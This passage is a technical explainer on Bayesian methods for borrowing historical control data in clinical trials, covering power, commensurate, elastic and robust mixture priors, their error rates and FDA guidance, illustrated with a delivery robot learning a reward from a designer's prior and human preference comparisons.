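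a = v₀ / (d² − v), or 1 if d² is below v + v₀

The prior keeps its full weight up to the cut-off, which corresponds to z = 1 in the earlier conflict test, and the weight falls quickly beyond that. For the robot, the weight a is 1 after 17 of 20, 0.15 after 13 and 0.03 after six. However, a correct prior produces a z above 1 in about a third of samples, so this rule will often discount a good prior because of noise.

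In *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study*, Lu, Toso and colleagues (2024) calculate such weights for a cancer trial with 40 current controls and 200 historical ones, of whom 30% responded. With one standard choice of starting prior, the weight is 1.00 if 30% of the current controls respond, 0.24 if 40% do and 0.03 if 50% do. The response rate among 40 patients has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a ten-point difference could easily arise by chance, yet it removes about three-quarters of the weight.

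Lu and colleagues don't rely on this calculation alone. The weight in their design is a product of three parts:

w = cap × w_d × (1 if the two response rates differ by less than the tolerance, otherwise 0)

The dynamic weight, w_d, can be the best-fitting value or a measure of how much the two posterior distributions overlap. The cap limits borrowing even when agreement is perfect. With a cap of 0.2, 200 historical patients never count for more than 40. The tolerance stops all borrowing once the difference is too large. A doctor or regulator can discuss the cap and tolerance without following the rest of the mathematics, which was one of the designers' aims.

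Elastic priors, which Jiang, Nie and Yuan (2020), in *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials*, introduced, also tie the discount to a difference that matters in practice. The old evidence keeps its mean, but its variance is divided by a weight g(T) between 0 and 1, where T measures the disagreement:

g(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(k₁ + k₂ log T))

The statistician sets k₁ and k₂ before the trial:

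1. Medical experts name a difference between old and current controls large enough to rule out borrowing.
2. A computer simulates many current control groups that match the old one, and records T for each.
3. It does the same for groups that differ from the old one by the experts' amount in either direction.
4. The statistician chooses k₁ and k₂ so that g is close to 1 (say 0.99) at a chosen percentile of the matching groups' T, and close to 0 (say 0.01) at a chosen percentile of the differing groups' T.

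The choice of percentiles balances the chance of detecting a real benefit against the risk of a false positive. Because the function is fixed in advance, a regulator can see how much the trial will borrow for any result. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, as both groups grow, an elastic prior comes to borrow all of the historical data if the true response rates are equal and none of it if they differ.

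Suppose the delivery company's simulations led it to choose a weight of 0.99 at z = 1 and 0.01 at z = 3. The designer's prior would then have a weight of 1.00 after 17 of 20, 0.22 after 13 and 0.001 after six. The next table compares the resulting estimates of θ with those from the other methods. The estimates for Lu and colleagues' design assume a cap of 0.5 and a tolerance of 20 percentage points around the designer's predicted share of 88%.

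| How the designer's prior is weighted | 17 of 20 choose faster | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight (a = 1) | 1.90 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| Fixed, a = 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Fixed, a = 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Normalised power prior, uniform prior on a | 1.85 | 0.97 | −0.56 |
| Best-fitting a | 1.90 | 0.78 | −0.76 |
| Elastic prior | 1.90 | 0.84 | −0.85 |
| Cap and tolerance | 1.85 | 0.62 | −0.85 |
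| No weight (comparisons alone) | 1.73 | 0.62 | −0.85 |

All the methods that respond to the data give the correct sign after six of 20 and stay close to the designer's prior after 17 of 20. The methods differ most after 13 of 20, where it is unclear whether the designer was wrong or the sample was unusual.

### Commensurate priors

A power prior assumes that the old and new studies share one true value, and then plays down the old evidence. Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*, instead allow the true values to differ. Their commensurate prior centres the new parameter on the old one:

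θ ~ N(θ₀, q)

Here θ₀ is the old study's true value and q is the variance of the difference between the two studies' true values. The studies are interchangeable if q is near zero, but the old study provides almost no information about the new one if q is very large.

For the robot, the designer's prior becomes N(2, 0.25 + q), where q is the extra variance. The marginal likelihood is highest at q = d² − v − v₀, or at zero if that is negative. When 17 of 20 comparisons favor the faster delivery, q is zero and the estimate stays at 1.90. With 13 of 20, q is about 1.4 and the estimate is 0.78. With six of 20, q is about 7.6 and the estimate is −0.76. In this last case, the probability that most people prefer the slower delivery is about 94%, compared with 6% under ordinary averaging and 96% from the comparisons alone.

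These estimates are the same as those from the best-fitting power, because adding variance q to a normal prior has the same effect as raising it to the power v₀/(v₀ + q). The two methods are therefore equivalent when there is one weight and one source.

Power priors and commensurate priors differ when there are several weights. A power prior discounts the whole data set by the same amount, whereas the commensurate prior in Chen, Santos and colleagues' tutorial gives each coefficient its own precision. An elastic prior can also inflate each variance separately. Separate discounting would suit a designer who is wrong about speed but right about noise and keeping a distance from people, because a single power would have to discount all three beliefs to correct the one about speed.

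The commensurate approach also helps when the designer is overconfident. The designer who guessed 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 got an estimate of 0.45 after six of 20. Choosing q by marginal likelihood changes the estimate to −0.67. Once there is a clear conflict, the fitted total variance depends on how far the guess was from the data, not on the designer's standard deviation.

### Why one old source is not enough

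An estimate of q from one historical source is based on a single observed difference. Measuring that difference more precisely wouldn't help, just as measuring two people a thousand times each wouldn't help to estimate how much people's heights vary.

In the robot example, q can't be estimated precisely from a single difference. After 13 of 20, the usual likelihood-based 95% interval for q runs from zero to about 240. Over that interval, the estimate of θ ranges from 1.27, with full trust in the designer, to 0.62, with none. After six of 20, the interval for q runs from 0.7 to about 1,000, although the estimate of θ stays negative throughout, between −0.28 and −0.85. Plugging in the best-fitting q ignores this uncertainty, so the resulting posterior is somewhat too narrow.

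A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on q, or on the precision 1/q, and averages over it. With so little data, the choice of prior can determine the answer. Wang, Poulin-Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating hybrid controls methodology in early-phase oncology trials*, compared three priors for the precision in simulations based on a bladder cancer trial. One was a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.001, which puts most of its weight on the studies being nearly identical, and another had shape 0.001 and rate 0.001, which leads to less borrowing. They preferred the latter, especially when the treatment effect differed between trials.

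The choice between these two gamma priors would determine whether the robot slows down. After six of 20, the prior that favors near-identical studies gives an estimate of about +0.19, and the other gives about −0.75. Neither prior is stated in terms of speed or deliveries, and a programmer could easily accept one of them as a software default.

Each additional source helps by adding an observed difference. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, stress that variation between studies is hard to assess when there are only a few. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about power priors, commensurate priors and other common methods. These methods need more historical studies, not just more patients in the existing one, to learn reliably whether to borrow. An elastic prior avoids estimating the variation, but only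 because people decide in advance how it should respond to disagreement.

A statistician with several historical sources can also discount each one separately. In *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026) describe a model in which each source has its own bias. A horseshoe prior on the biases pulls small ones strongly towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged, so the analysis can discount one bad source and still borrow from the others. They recommend reporting how much the analysis borrowed from each source where possible, since methods with similar estimates can borrow quite different amounts from each source.

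A reward designer could do something similar with a hand-written formula, reward code written by a language model, and a reward inferred from demonstrations. Three sources are very few, and they might share an error. For example, a language model asked to write a reward for a delivery robot may well make the same assumption about speed as the designer.

### What changes when the prior is a designer's reward

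Historical controls are data with a sample size, so a = 0.2 has a definite meaning, and their records allow adjustments that a summary does not. Harton and colleagues, for example, use each old patient's characteristics to estimate the probability, e, that such a patient would be in the new trial. They keep the most similar patients and weight each in proportion to e/(1 − e). A company with old comparisons from another building could likewise give more weight to those involving similar deliveries.

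The precision of a designer's reward comes only from a stated standard deviation, and changing that number is equivalent to changing a. The designer's prior with a = 0.5 is the same as a prior with a = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. "We gave the proxy half weight" is therefore meaningless unless the company also says what full weight would be. Labelling pairs with the proxy reward doesn't solve this, because the company decides how many labels to generate.

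The gap is most obvious when the proxy reward is a single function with no standard deviation. Its variance is zero, and dividing zero by any power a leaves zero, so a power prior cannot discount it. A commensurate prior can discount it by adding variance. After six of 20 it would give −0.76, as it did for the designer with a standard deviation of 0.5. But after 17 of 20 the best-fitting extra variance is zero, and the learner would be certain that θ is 2 after only 20 answers.

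The company therefore has to assign the proxy a sample size before using any of these methods. If it decides that the designer's opinion on speed is worth at most 10 comparisons, the conversion used earlier gives a variance of about 0.4 at an even split, or a standard deviation of 0.63. The prior then counts for no more than 10 comparisons even if it agrees with the feedback, and it can count for fewer if it disagrees.

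A company that has built several robots could estimate the variance by comparing each earlier designer's guess with what people later preferred, then setting the variance from the typical size of the errors. Those past guesses would serve as the earlier trials. The precision of the estimate would depend more on the number of guesses than on the number of comparisons behind each one.

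## Mixture priors and the weight they give to historical data

A company that has built several robots has a record of how far off its designers' guesses about the reward tend to be. Statisticians can similarly use several earlier trials to predict the results of a new trial's control group, then add a second, vague prior in case the prediction is wrong. Once the new data arrive, they use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight to give each prior.

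### Predicting a new trial from earlier ones

The meta-analytic-predictive prior, or MAP prior, which Neuenschwander and colleagues described in 2010, takes three steps:

1. Assume that each trial's true control value comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
2. Estimate μ and τ from the earlier trials.
3. Treat the new trial as another draw from that distribution.

If the estimate of μ has standard error s, the new trial's control value has mean μ and variance τ² + s². Larger earlier trials reduce s but do not change τ.

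A trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, used this approach. In the data that Ohigashi and colleagues reanalyse, 127 of 513 control patients in eight earlier trials responded, with rates ranging from 11.5% to 37.3% across trials. A simple calculation on the log-odds scale gives a mean of −1.08, or about 25%, with s = 0.15 and τ = 0.28. This τ is within the usual range of 0.1 to 0.5 that Ohigashi, Maruo and colleagues (2024) cite in *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data*. The predicted response rate for a new control group is 15% to 39%, compared with 21% to 29% if the 513 patients are pooled as if they came from one trial. Allowing for variation between trials reduces the effective sample size from 513 to about 53. A full Bayesian analysis also averages over plausible values of τ, which gives the prediction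 wider tails.

One outlying trial can cause much of the reduction in the weight given to historical data. Without the trial in which only nine of 78 controls responded, the same simple calculation estimates τ as zero, and all 435 remaining patients would count in full. The 2024 paper criticises MAP priors because a few discordant trials pull the predicted mean towards themselves and also reduce borrowing from the trials that agree.

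The secukinumab trial itself had six patients in its control group, of whom one responded, against 14 of 23 on the drug.

### Adding a vague component

A MAP prior still assumes that the new trial resembles the old ones. In 2014 Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust version, which mixes the MAP prior with a vague prior:

p(θ) = w × p_I(θ) + (1 − w) × p_V(θ)

Here p_I is the informative component, p_V is the vague one, and w is the initial weight on the informative component. The informative component can come from a designer's belief instead of a meta-analysis.

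The derivation of the updated weight is short, and Chen and colleagues set it out in their tutorial. Multiply both components by the likelihood. The product of the likelihood and p_I has the shape of the ordinary posterior under p_I, multiplied by a constant Z_I, the marginal likelihood of the data under that component. The same holds for p_V and Z_V. So the posterior is again a mixture, of the two ordinary posteriors, and the odds on the informative component are

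new odds = initial odds × (Z_I / Z_V)

Whichever component predicted the data better gains weight.

Suppose the delivery company puts half the initial weight on the designer's N(2, 0.5²) and half on N(0, 2²). The second component is centered on no preference and carries about as much information as a single comparison. If the comparisons give an estimate m with variance v, then Z_I is the height of the N(2, 0.25 + v) curve at m, and Z_V is the height of the N(0, 4 + v) curve at m.

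| People choosing the faster delivery | Z_I | Z_V | Weight on the designer's component | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.135 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 13 of 20 | 0.076 | 0.186 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.00014 | 0.178 | 0.0008 | −0.80 | 0.48 |

After six of 20, the robot slows down, and the probability that most people prefer the slower delivery is about 95%. The standard deviations are also more sensible than with the single normal prior, which gave slightly smaller ones when the data contradicted the designer. The mixture's standard deviation is largest after 13 of 20, when it is unclear which component is right. At 0.53, it is even larger than the 0.47 that the comparisons alone would give.

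The same arithmetic applies to the secukinumab data. If the statisticians had weighted the MAP prior and a uniform prior for the response rate equally, one response in six would have raised the MAP prior's weight to about 0.70, and five in six would have cut it to about 0.05. Trials that have used robust mixtures include one of a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and one of mepolizumab in Chinese patients with severe asthma (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024, *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*).

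A mixture prior can also discount a proxy reward that comes as a single function, whereas a power prior can't. If the company puts half the prior weight on θ being exactly 2, the weight on that component becomes 0.81 after 17 of 20, 0.06 after 13 of 20, and practically zero after 6 of 20.

### Why a mixture lets go of the prior

A single normal prior is never discounted, because its pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its conflict with the data. The next table shows how far three priors move the estimate towards the designer's value of 2 for different comparison results. The variance of the comparisons stays at 0.24, its value after six of the 20.

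| Estimate from the comparisons | Pull of the single normal prior | Pull of the mixture | Pull of a Student t prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| −3 | 2.44 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The difference comes from the thin tails of the normal curve. Far from 2, nearly all of the mixture's density comes from the vague component, whose density falls slowly. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a prior with an added weak component as heavy-tailed.

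The Student t distribution is another heavy-tailed prior. The one in the table has the designer's centre, a scale of 0.5 and three degrees of freedom, and its column gives the shift in the posterior's peak. If d is the distance from the peak to the prior's centre, a normal prior with variance v₀ exerts a pull of v·d/v₀, which grows for ever. A t prior with scale s and ν degrees of freedom exerts a pull of

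v(ν + 1)d / (νs² + d²)

This rises at first and then falls towards zero. The t prior gives way to the data more slowly than the mixture does, but it needs no second component or initial weight. After six of 20, its posterior peaks at −0.51.

The mixture's pull starts to grow again in the last rows because the vague component is itself a normal prior centred on zero. The effect is small here, but it can matter in a small trial with an extreme conflict. Weru and colleagues remove it by giving the vague component a t distribution, which takes more computation.

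Discounting the designer's prior reward is only desirable if the feedback is sound. If the software had swapped the labels on the videos, the mixture would discount a correct prior reward just as quickly.

### One weight for a whole reward function

A reward function contains many beliefs, but a single mixture weight applies to all of them. Suppose the designer holds ten beliefs like the one about speed, and the company collects 20 separate comparisons for each. Six of the 20 comparisons support the belief about speed, while 17 of 20 support each of the other nine. The data for each of those nine beliefs multiply the odds on the designer's component by 3.5, and the data for speed divide them by about 1,260. Because the designer was right about the other nine, the designer's component ends up with a weight of 0.98, and the robot hurries because the posterior mean for speed is +0.52.

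Ten separate mixtures would avoid this, since the speed belief would again end with a weight of 0.0008. But a designer who has been wrong nine times is probably less reliable on the tenth question, and separate mixtures don't use that record.

### Choosing the initial weight

The initial weight matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. After 13 of 20, an initial weight of 0.1 on the designer falls to 0.04, with a posterior mean of 0.62, and an initial weight of 0.9 falls to 0.79, with a posterior mean of 1.12. After six of 20, even an initial weight of 0.99 falls to 0.07, and the robot still slows down.

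When people disagree about the initial weight, a statistician can work out how much weight a conclusion needs and ask whether that much is justified. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* uses a robust mixture for one subgroup of a trial and builds the informative component from the remaining patients. Weru and colleagues describe how this works for adolescents in a trial made up mostly of adults. The statistician finds the tipping point, which is the smallest initial weight at which the analysis shows a benefit for adolescents, and doctors then judge whether the two groups are similar enough to justify it. For the robot, the tipping point after six of 20 is an initial weight of 99.95%, so anyone who wants it to keep hurrying has to be at least that sure of the designer.

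Putting a probability distribution on the weight w gives the same prior for θ as fixing w at its mean, because the prior is linear in w. This is not true of the exponent in a power prior.

The meaning of the vague component's weight is also unclear. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* treats it as the probability that old and new controls conflict. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, object that the weight only expresses confidence in one component relative to the other, so it has no meaning until the statistician specifies how wide the vague component is.

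### A vague component can be too vague

Widening the vague component makes it less neutral, although a cautious programmer might widen it to make it as neutral as possible. The table keeps the initial weight at one half and changes only the width.

| Standard deviation of the vague component | Designer's weight after 13 of 20 | Posterior mean | Designer's weight after 6 of 20 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
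| 2 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.0008 | −0.80 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.007 | −0.84 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.07 | −0.76 |
| 20,000 | 0.9997 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Statisticians call this the Lindley paradox, after Dennis Lindley. A wider vague component spreads its probability over more values, so it gives less to the result that occurred. The designer's component predicted 13 of 20 badly, but a component with a standard deviation of 200 on the log-odds scale predicted it far worse, because it gives a probability of 98% to preferences more lopsided than 99 to 1. With no limit on the width, the mixture favors the designer's component whatever people say.

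*Model averaging for robust extrapolation in evidence synthesis* (2018) advises analysts who want more protection to raise the vague component's probability and keep its width realistic. A common default is the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation. Weru and colleagues warn that this is not negligible in a very small trial. For log-odds, they mention a normal prior with variance π²/3 (a standard deviation of 1.8), which is nearly uniform on the percentage scale. The robot's N(0, 2²) prior is close to both this and the unit-information prior.

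Ratta and colleagues show that a very wide component is safe if the initial weight changes with it. Let D be the distance from the comparisons' estimate to the informative component's centre, and let u_I and u_V be the standard deviations of the results that the two components predict. When the vague component is very wide,

new odds ≈ initial odds × (u_V / u_I) × exp(−D² / 2u_I²)

Widening the component raises u_V, and lowering the initial odds in proportion cancels the effect. With a standard deviation of 200, an initial weight of about 1% on the designer brings the weight after 13 of 20 back to 0.29. A wide component is useful because its centre no longer matters and it exerts no pull of its own.

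A designer who set an initial weight of 1% would seem to have no faith in the prior, so Ratta and colleagues suggest that the designer instead choose the result that would leave them undecided about whether the old data are relevant, then use the formula to calculate the weight. A designer who would be undecided at 12 of 20 needs an initial weight of 0.84 if the vague component has a standard deviation of 2, and 0.05 if it has one of 200. With the original choice of one half and a standard deviation of 2, the point of indecision falls between 14 and 15 of 20. The company might find that too strict or too lenient, but a number of people is easier to argue about than w.

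*Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) removes the second prior. Its posterior mixes the informed analysis with one that borrows nothing. The weight on the informed analysis can't rise above its initial value, so that value caps borrowing. In an ordinary robust mixture the weight can rise, as it did from 0.50 to 0.78 after the result of 17 of 20.

### Letting the data set the initial weight

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAM*, avoid choosing the weight by hand. Their self-adapting mixture prior asks which of two statements explains the new data better: that the new control group matches the old estimate, or that it differs by a margin δ, the smallest difference that doctors would consider important. The likelihood ratio is

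R = P(data | old estimate) / the larger of P(data | old estimate + δ) and P(data | old estimate − δ)

and the initial weight is w = R / (1 + R).

*SAMprior for Binary Endpoints* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) gives an example where nine earlier trials predict a response rate of 36% and δ is 20 percentage points. If 10 of 35 new controls respond, the data are about four times as probable at 36% as at 16%, so w is 0.80.

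For the robot, a margin of 20 points below the designer's predicted 88% gives the designer's prior an initial weight of 0.81 after 17 of 20, 0.03 after 13 and almost zero after six. Bayes' rule then updates these weights to 0.94, 0.01 and almost zero. With the initial weight fixed at one half, the updated weight after 13 of 20 was 0.29. It drops further here because the margin makes 68% the rival hypothesis, and 13 of 20, or 65%, is much closer to 68% than to 88%.

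The objection to this method is that it uses the data twice. After a result of 13 of 20, the same 20 answers lower the initial weight and then lower it again through the marginal likelihoods. The guarantees of Bayes' rule depend on the prior describing what the learner believed before seeing the data. Chen and colleagues classify the method as empirical Bayes, the general name for choosing a prior using the data, and leave it out of their comparisons partly for this reason.

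Weru and colleagues, who centre the vague component on the new data, respond to the same objection. They concede that empirical Bayes methods lose the guarantee of Bayesian optimality, but say the estimates often perform well over repeated trials, and they found no problems in their own simulations. Yang, Zhao and colleagues add that an automatic rule leaves less room for data dredging, because nobody can choose the weight after seeing which one gives the answer they want. This holds only if the statistician fixes δ in advance.

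Yang and Yuan's simulations support the claim about performance but also show a drawback. The table gives the typical error in the estimated control response rate, in percentage points, for 35 new controls when the rate predicted from the old trials is 36%.

| True response rate of the new controls | No borrowing | Robust MAP prior with w = 0.5 | Self-adapting mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
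| 60% | 7.9 | 10.4 | 9.1 |

The self-adapting weight limits the damage when the old trials mislead, though both methods still do worse than no borrowing at 60%. It also loses some of the benefit when the old trials are not misleading. A learner whose prior may be badly wrong would probably accept that trade-off, but using the data twice makes its stated uncertainty harder to trust.

### Measuring how much the analysis borrowed

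The 2026 review by Ohigashi and colleagues recommends using the effective historical sample size to measure how many patients' worth of information the analysis took from the old trials, which neither the initial nor the final weight shows. The effective historical sample size is the effective sample size of the posterior minus the number of new controls.

In a rough version of this measure for the robot, based on posterior precision, the single normal prior is worth 31 comparisons after a result of 17 out of 20, 18 after 13 and 19 after six. The mixture prior is worth 16, −4 and 1 in the same three cases. The −4 means the unresolved conflict left the learner less certain than the 20 answers alone would have.

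Published treatment effects can hide large differences of this kind. When the review applied eight borrowing methods to the secukinumab data, all showed a benefit with broadly similar uncertainty intervals, but the information they borrowed was equivalent to anywhere from 27 to 269 patients. In a trial of resveratrol for Alzheimer's disease, which had 55 new controls, the equivalent number ranged from 9 with a MAP prior to 259 with a method that groups similar trials together.

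The review also finds that MAP priors, robust or not, do not directly measure how much each old trial contributed, because they merge the trials before the new data arrive. In the secukinumab example, three methods that keep the sources separate identified the earlier trial with the 11.5% response rate as the least compatible. A company that merges a designer's formula, a language model's code and a reward inferred from demonstrations into one informative component would find it similarly hard to tell which of them was wrong.

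## What adaptive borrowing costs in errors and sample size

Eight borrowing methods gave similar answers on the secukinumab data, so a single trial can't show which method to trust. Statisticians instead simulate thousands of trials in which they know the truth. They usually fix the old data, vary the true response rate of the new controls, and record four quantities:

- The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is how often the trial declares a useless drug effective.
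- Power is how often the trial detects a drug that works.
- Bias is the average error of the estimate, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative.
- Mean squared error is the average squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

*Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* (2026) treats power and the false positive rate as the main measures, because researchers borrow to gain power and worry most about false positives.

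### How the errors change with the gap

*Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (Viele, Berry and colleagues, 2014) examines a trial with 200 patients on a new drug and 200 controls. In an earlier study, 65 of 100 controls responded. If statisticians ignore the earlier study, the false-positive rate stays below 2.5%, and the trial has about 70% power to detect an improvement of 12 percentage points.

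Pooling all 100 old controls with the new ones improves both the false-positive rate and the chance of detecting an effective drug if the true response rate of the new controls is between about 61% and 67%. Viele and colleagues call this range the "sweet spot". Below it, the old data make the control group look too good, so the trial more often misses effective drugs. Above it, the old data make the control group look too bad, so useless drugs can look effective, and the false-positive rate approaches 20% at a true control rate of 80%.

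A method called test-then-pool limits this damage. The statistician tests whether the old and new controls differ, pools them if the test finds no significant difference, and otherwise ignores the old ones. With a threshold of 0.10 for that test, the trial pools the controls if 109 of the 200 new ones respond, but not if 108 do. When the true response rate is 75%, ten points above the old study's, the trial still pools about 40% of the time. False positives increase most at around this rate or slightly above it. When the difference is much larger, the trial nearly always ignores the old data, and its error rates return to those of a trial that never borrowed.

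A fixed discount, such as counting each old patient as 0.4 of a new one, slows the rise in false positives, but the rate keeps climbing instead of coming back down as the gap between the old and new data widens.

The fewer new patients there are, the larger a gap has to be to show up in the data. In Yang and Yuan's simulations with only 35 new controls, borrowing still did harm at a gap of 24 points. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* (2022) recommends adaptive borrowing only if researchers can rule out large differences in advance, or if the method performs well over a wide range of differences.

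Viele and colleagues also consider a trial with no control group, which compares the drug with a fixed target of 65%. They note that this is equivalent to borrowing infinitely many past patients. If the true control rate is 70% instead of 65%, the false-positive rate exceeds 20%. A learner that takes a proxy reward literally also treats its prior as if infinite data supported it.

### Why borrowing can't raise power under a strict limit

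Since adaptive methods borrow less when the data disagree, it might seem possible to gain power at small gaps without paying for it in false positives. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that this is typically impossible. The argument has three steps:

1. The old data are already fixed when the new trial starts. So any borrowing method, however elaborate, amounts to a list of the new results that would count as success.
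2. In many standard settings, one such list has the highest power among all lists that respect a given false-positive limit, whatever the drug's true effect. Statisticians call it the uniformly most powerful test.
3. A borrowing method that respects the limit is one of the competing lists, so it can't have more power than that test.

Their example is a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. A response rate of 20% would be uninteresting, and 12 of 40 adults responded in an earlier trial. They declare success if the posterior probability that the children's response rate exceeds 20% is at least 0.95, or if an ordinary test is significant at the 5% level. The first two columns below come from their example, and the error rates follow from the binomial distribution.

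| Method | Children who must respond | False-positive rate at a true rate of 20% | Power at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with weight 0.5, robust mixture, or hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Power prior with best-fitting weight, or test-then-pool | 11 | 16% | 69% |

The only effect of all five borrowing methods is to lower the number of responders required. A statistician without the adult data could gain the same power by accepting more false positives. To bring the false-positive rate back below 5%, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues raise the required posterior probability to between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the method. Each Bayesian method then requires 13 responders again, so the adult data no longer affect the decision. A stricter significance level has the same effect on test-then-pool.

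The result depends on treating the old data as fixed. If both sets of patients came from the same population and the researchers had planned a joint analysis, the extra patients could raise power within the limit. The proof also requires that a most powerful test exist. For some comparisons, including two groups' response rates, there is a most powerful test only among unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to come out positive when the drug works as when it doesn't. The result then applies to unbiased borrowing methods.

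### Is strict control the right standard?

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that researchers can still borrow from old evidence, but must give up strict control of type I error to do so. A strict limit has to hold whatever the truth is, including in cases that the old evidence makes very unlikely, though only one case is true in any real trial. If the old evidence is reliable, borrowing makes the final decision more accurate. They therefore argue that researchers should focus on whether to trust the prior.

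Viele and colleagues make the same case with a basketball player who has made 130 of 200 free throws (65%) this season. An estimate of the player's current accuracy that relied on this record would be far too low if the player had suddenly become a 90% shooter, but few players improve that much mid-season. Similarly, if several large trials all found control rates near 65%, a critic who worries that the current rate is 90% should explain why that is plausible.

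In *Bayesian methods* (2023), researchers planning a sepsis trial called Tigris describe using an earlier trial to form a prior that favours the treatment. They acknowledge that if the treatment has no effect, a 95% threshold gives a false-positive rate above 5%. They argue that a stricter threshold, such as 99%, would cancel the gain in power and leave no reason to use the prior.

This defence depends on the quality of the old evidence, which researchers can distort without falsifying any of it. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (2025) gives an example with three earlier trials, whose control response rates were 15%, 20% and 25%. A researcher might give a plausible reason for dropping the third, such as its age. The average would then fall from 20% to 17.5%, making any new drug look better.

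The simulations behind that study generate new historical trials and a new randomised trial in every run. One set has eight historical trials with 30 controls each and a new trial of 60 patients. Test-then-pool and the robust MAP prior both pass on some of the selection bias. This can happen even if the old and new patients come from the same population, when there is no real difference for an adaptive method to detect. A robotics company would make the same mistake if it estimated its designers' reliability only from projects that went well.

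### The FDA's position

In its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the FDA accepts that a strict limit may be unsuitable for a trial that borrows. The guidance's recommendations are nonbinding. The FDA's website still listed it as a draft in February, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since.

Under the guidance, a company that uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complex adaptive design can choose a success threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at the usual 2.5%. If it uses them to borrow information, it can agree with the FDA to judge the design by other measures, such as the share of simulated successes in which the drug really works or the power averaged over a range of plausible effects.

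These measures depend on which effects the simulation treats as plausible. The FDA therefore distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from the design prior, which generates the true effects in the simulation. It recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. If a company used its analysis prior for both, it would be testing that prior only under the assumption that it is correct.

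The FDA describes fixed and adaptive methods of discounting but requires neither. Adaptive methods protect better against prior–data conflict, but the company has to choose and justify more settings. The FDA warns in particular against using adult results at full strength in a trial of children, because the adult evidence alone would often meet the success criterion before any child had taken part, and could overwhelm the children's results.

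Before the trial, companies should simulate a broad range of conflicts between the prior and the trial data, including the case in which the drug has no effect. Afterwards, they should report any conflict and show how the results change with more or less borrowing. The FDA advises against using the rise in the false-positive rate to measure a prior's influence. That rate is calculated assuming the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior based on evidence of an effect. Adaptive methods also borrow less when the observed effect is small.

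Bayesian methods are allowed, but borrowing is still not routine. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) emphasizes that companies must also justify the prior, set explicit success criteria, and evaluate the design in advance. The FDA's own examples include Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection that it approved in 2022. The main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

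### The moderately wrong prior reward

A reward learner doesn't usually have to meet a limit on false positives, but its errors follow the same pattern. The next table gives the typical error in the delivery robot's estimate of θ for different gaps between the designer's guess of 2 and the true value. The estimate from the comparisons has a variance of 0.24 throughout, about what 20 comparisons give. "Test first" means using the designer's prior unless the conflict test gives a p-value below 0.05. The mixture is the one from the previous section, with equal initial weights.

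| Gap between guess and truth | Prior ignored | Full weight | Test first | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Both adaptive methods do the most harm at a gap of about 1.5 and almost none at 3. The mixture has a smaller worst error than testing first, but it gains less when the designer is right. At a gap of 1, testing first is worse than either always using the prior or never using it. The test keeps the prior in 78% of samples. In the rest, chance has usually pushed the estimate from the comparisons too far from the designer's guess, and the prior would have helped correct it.

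The pattern arises because small errors take more comparisons to detect than large ones. If the guess is too high by 1, 73% of people choose the faster delivery instead of the expected 88%, and if it is too high by 3, only 27% do. If the company tests the guess itself at the 0.05 level, it needs about 45 comparisons for at least an 80% chance of detecting an error of 1, but only three for an error of 3.

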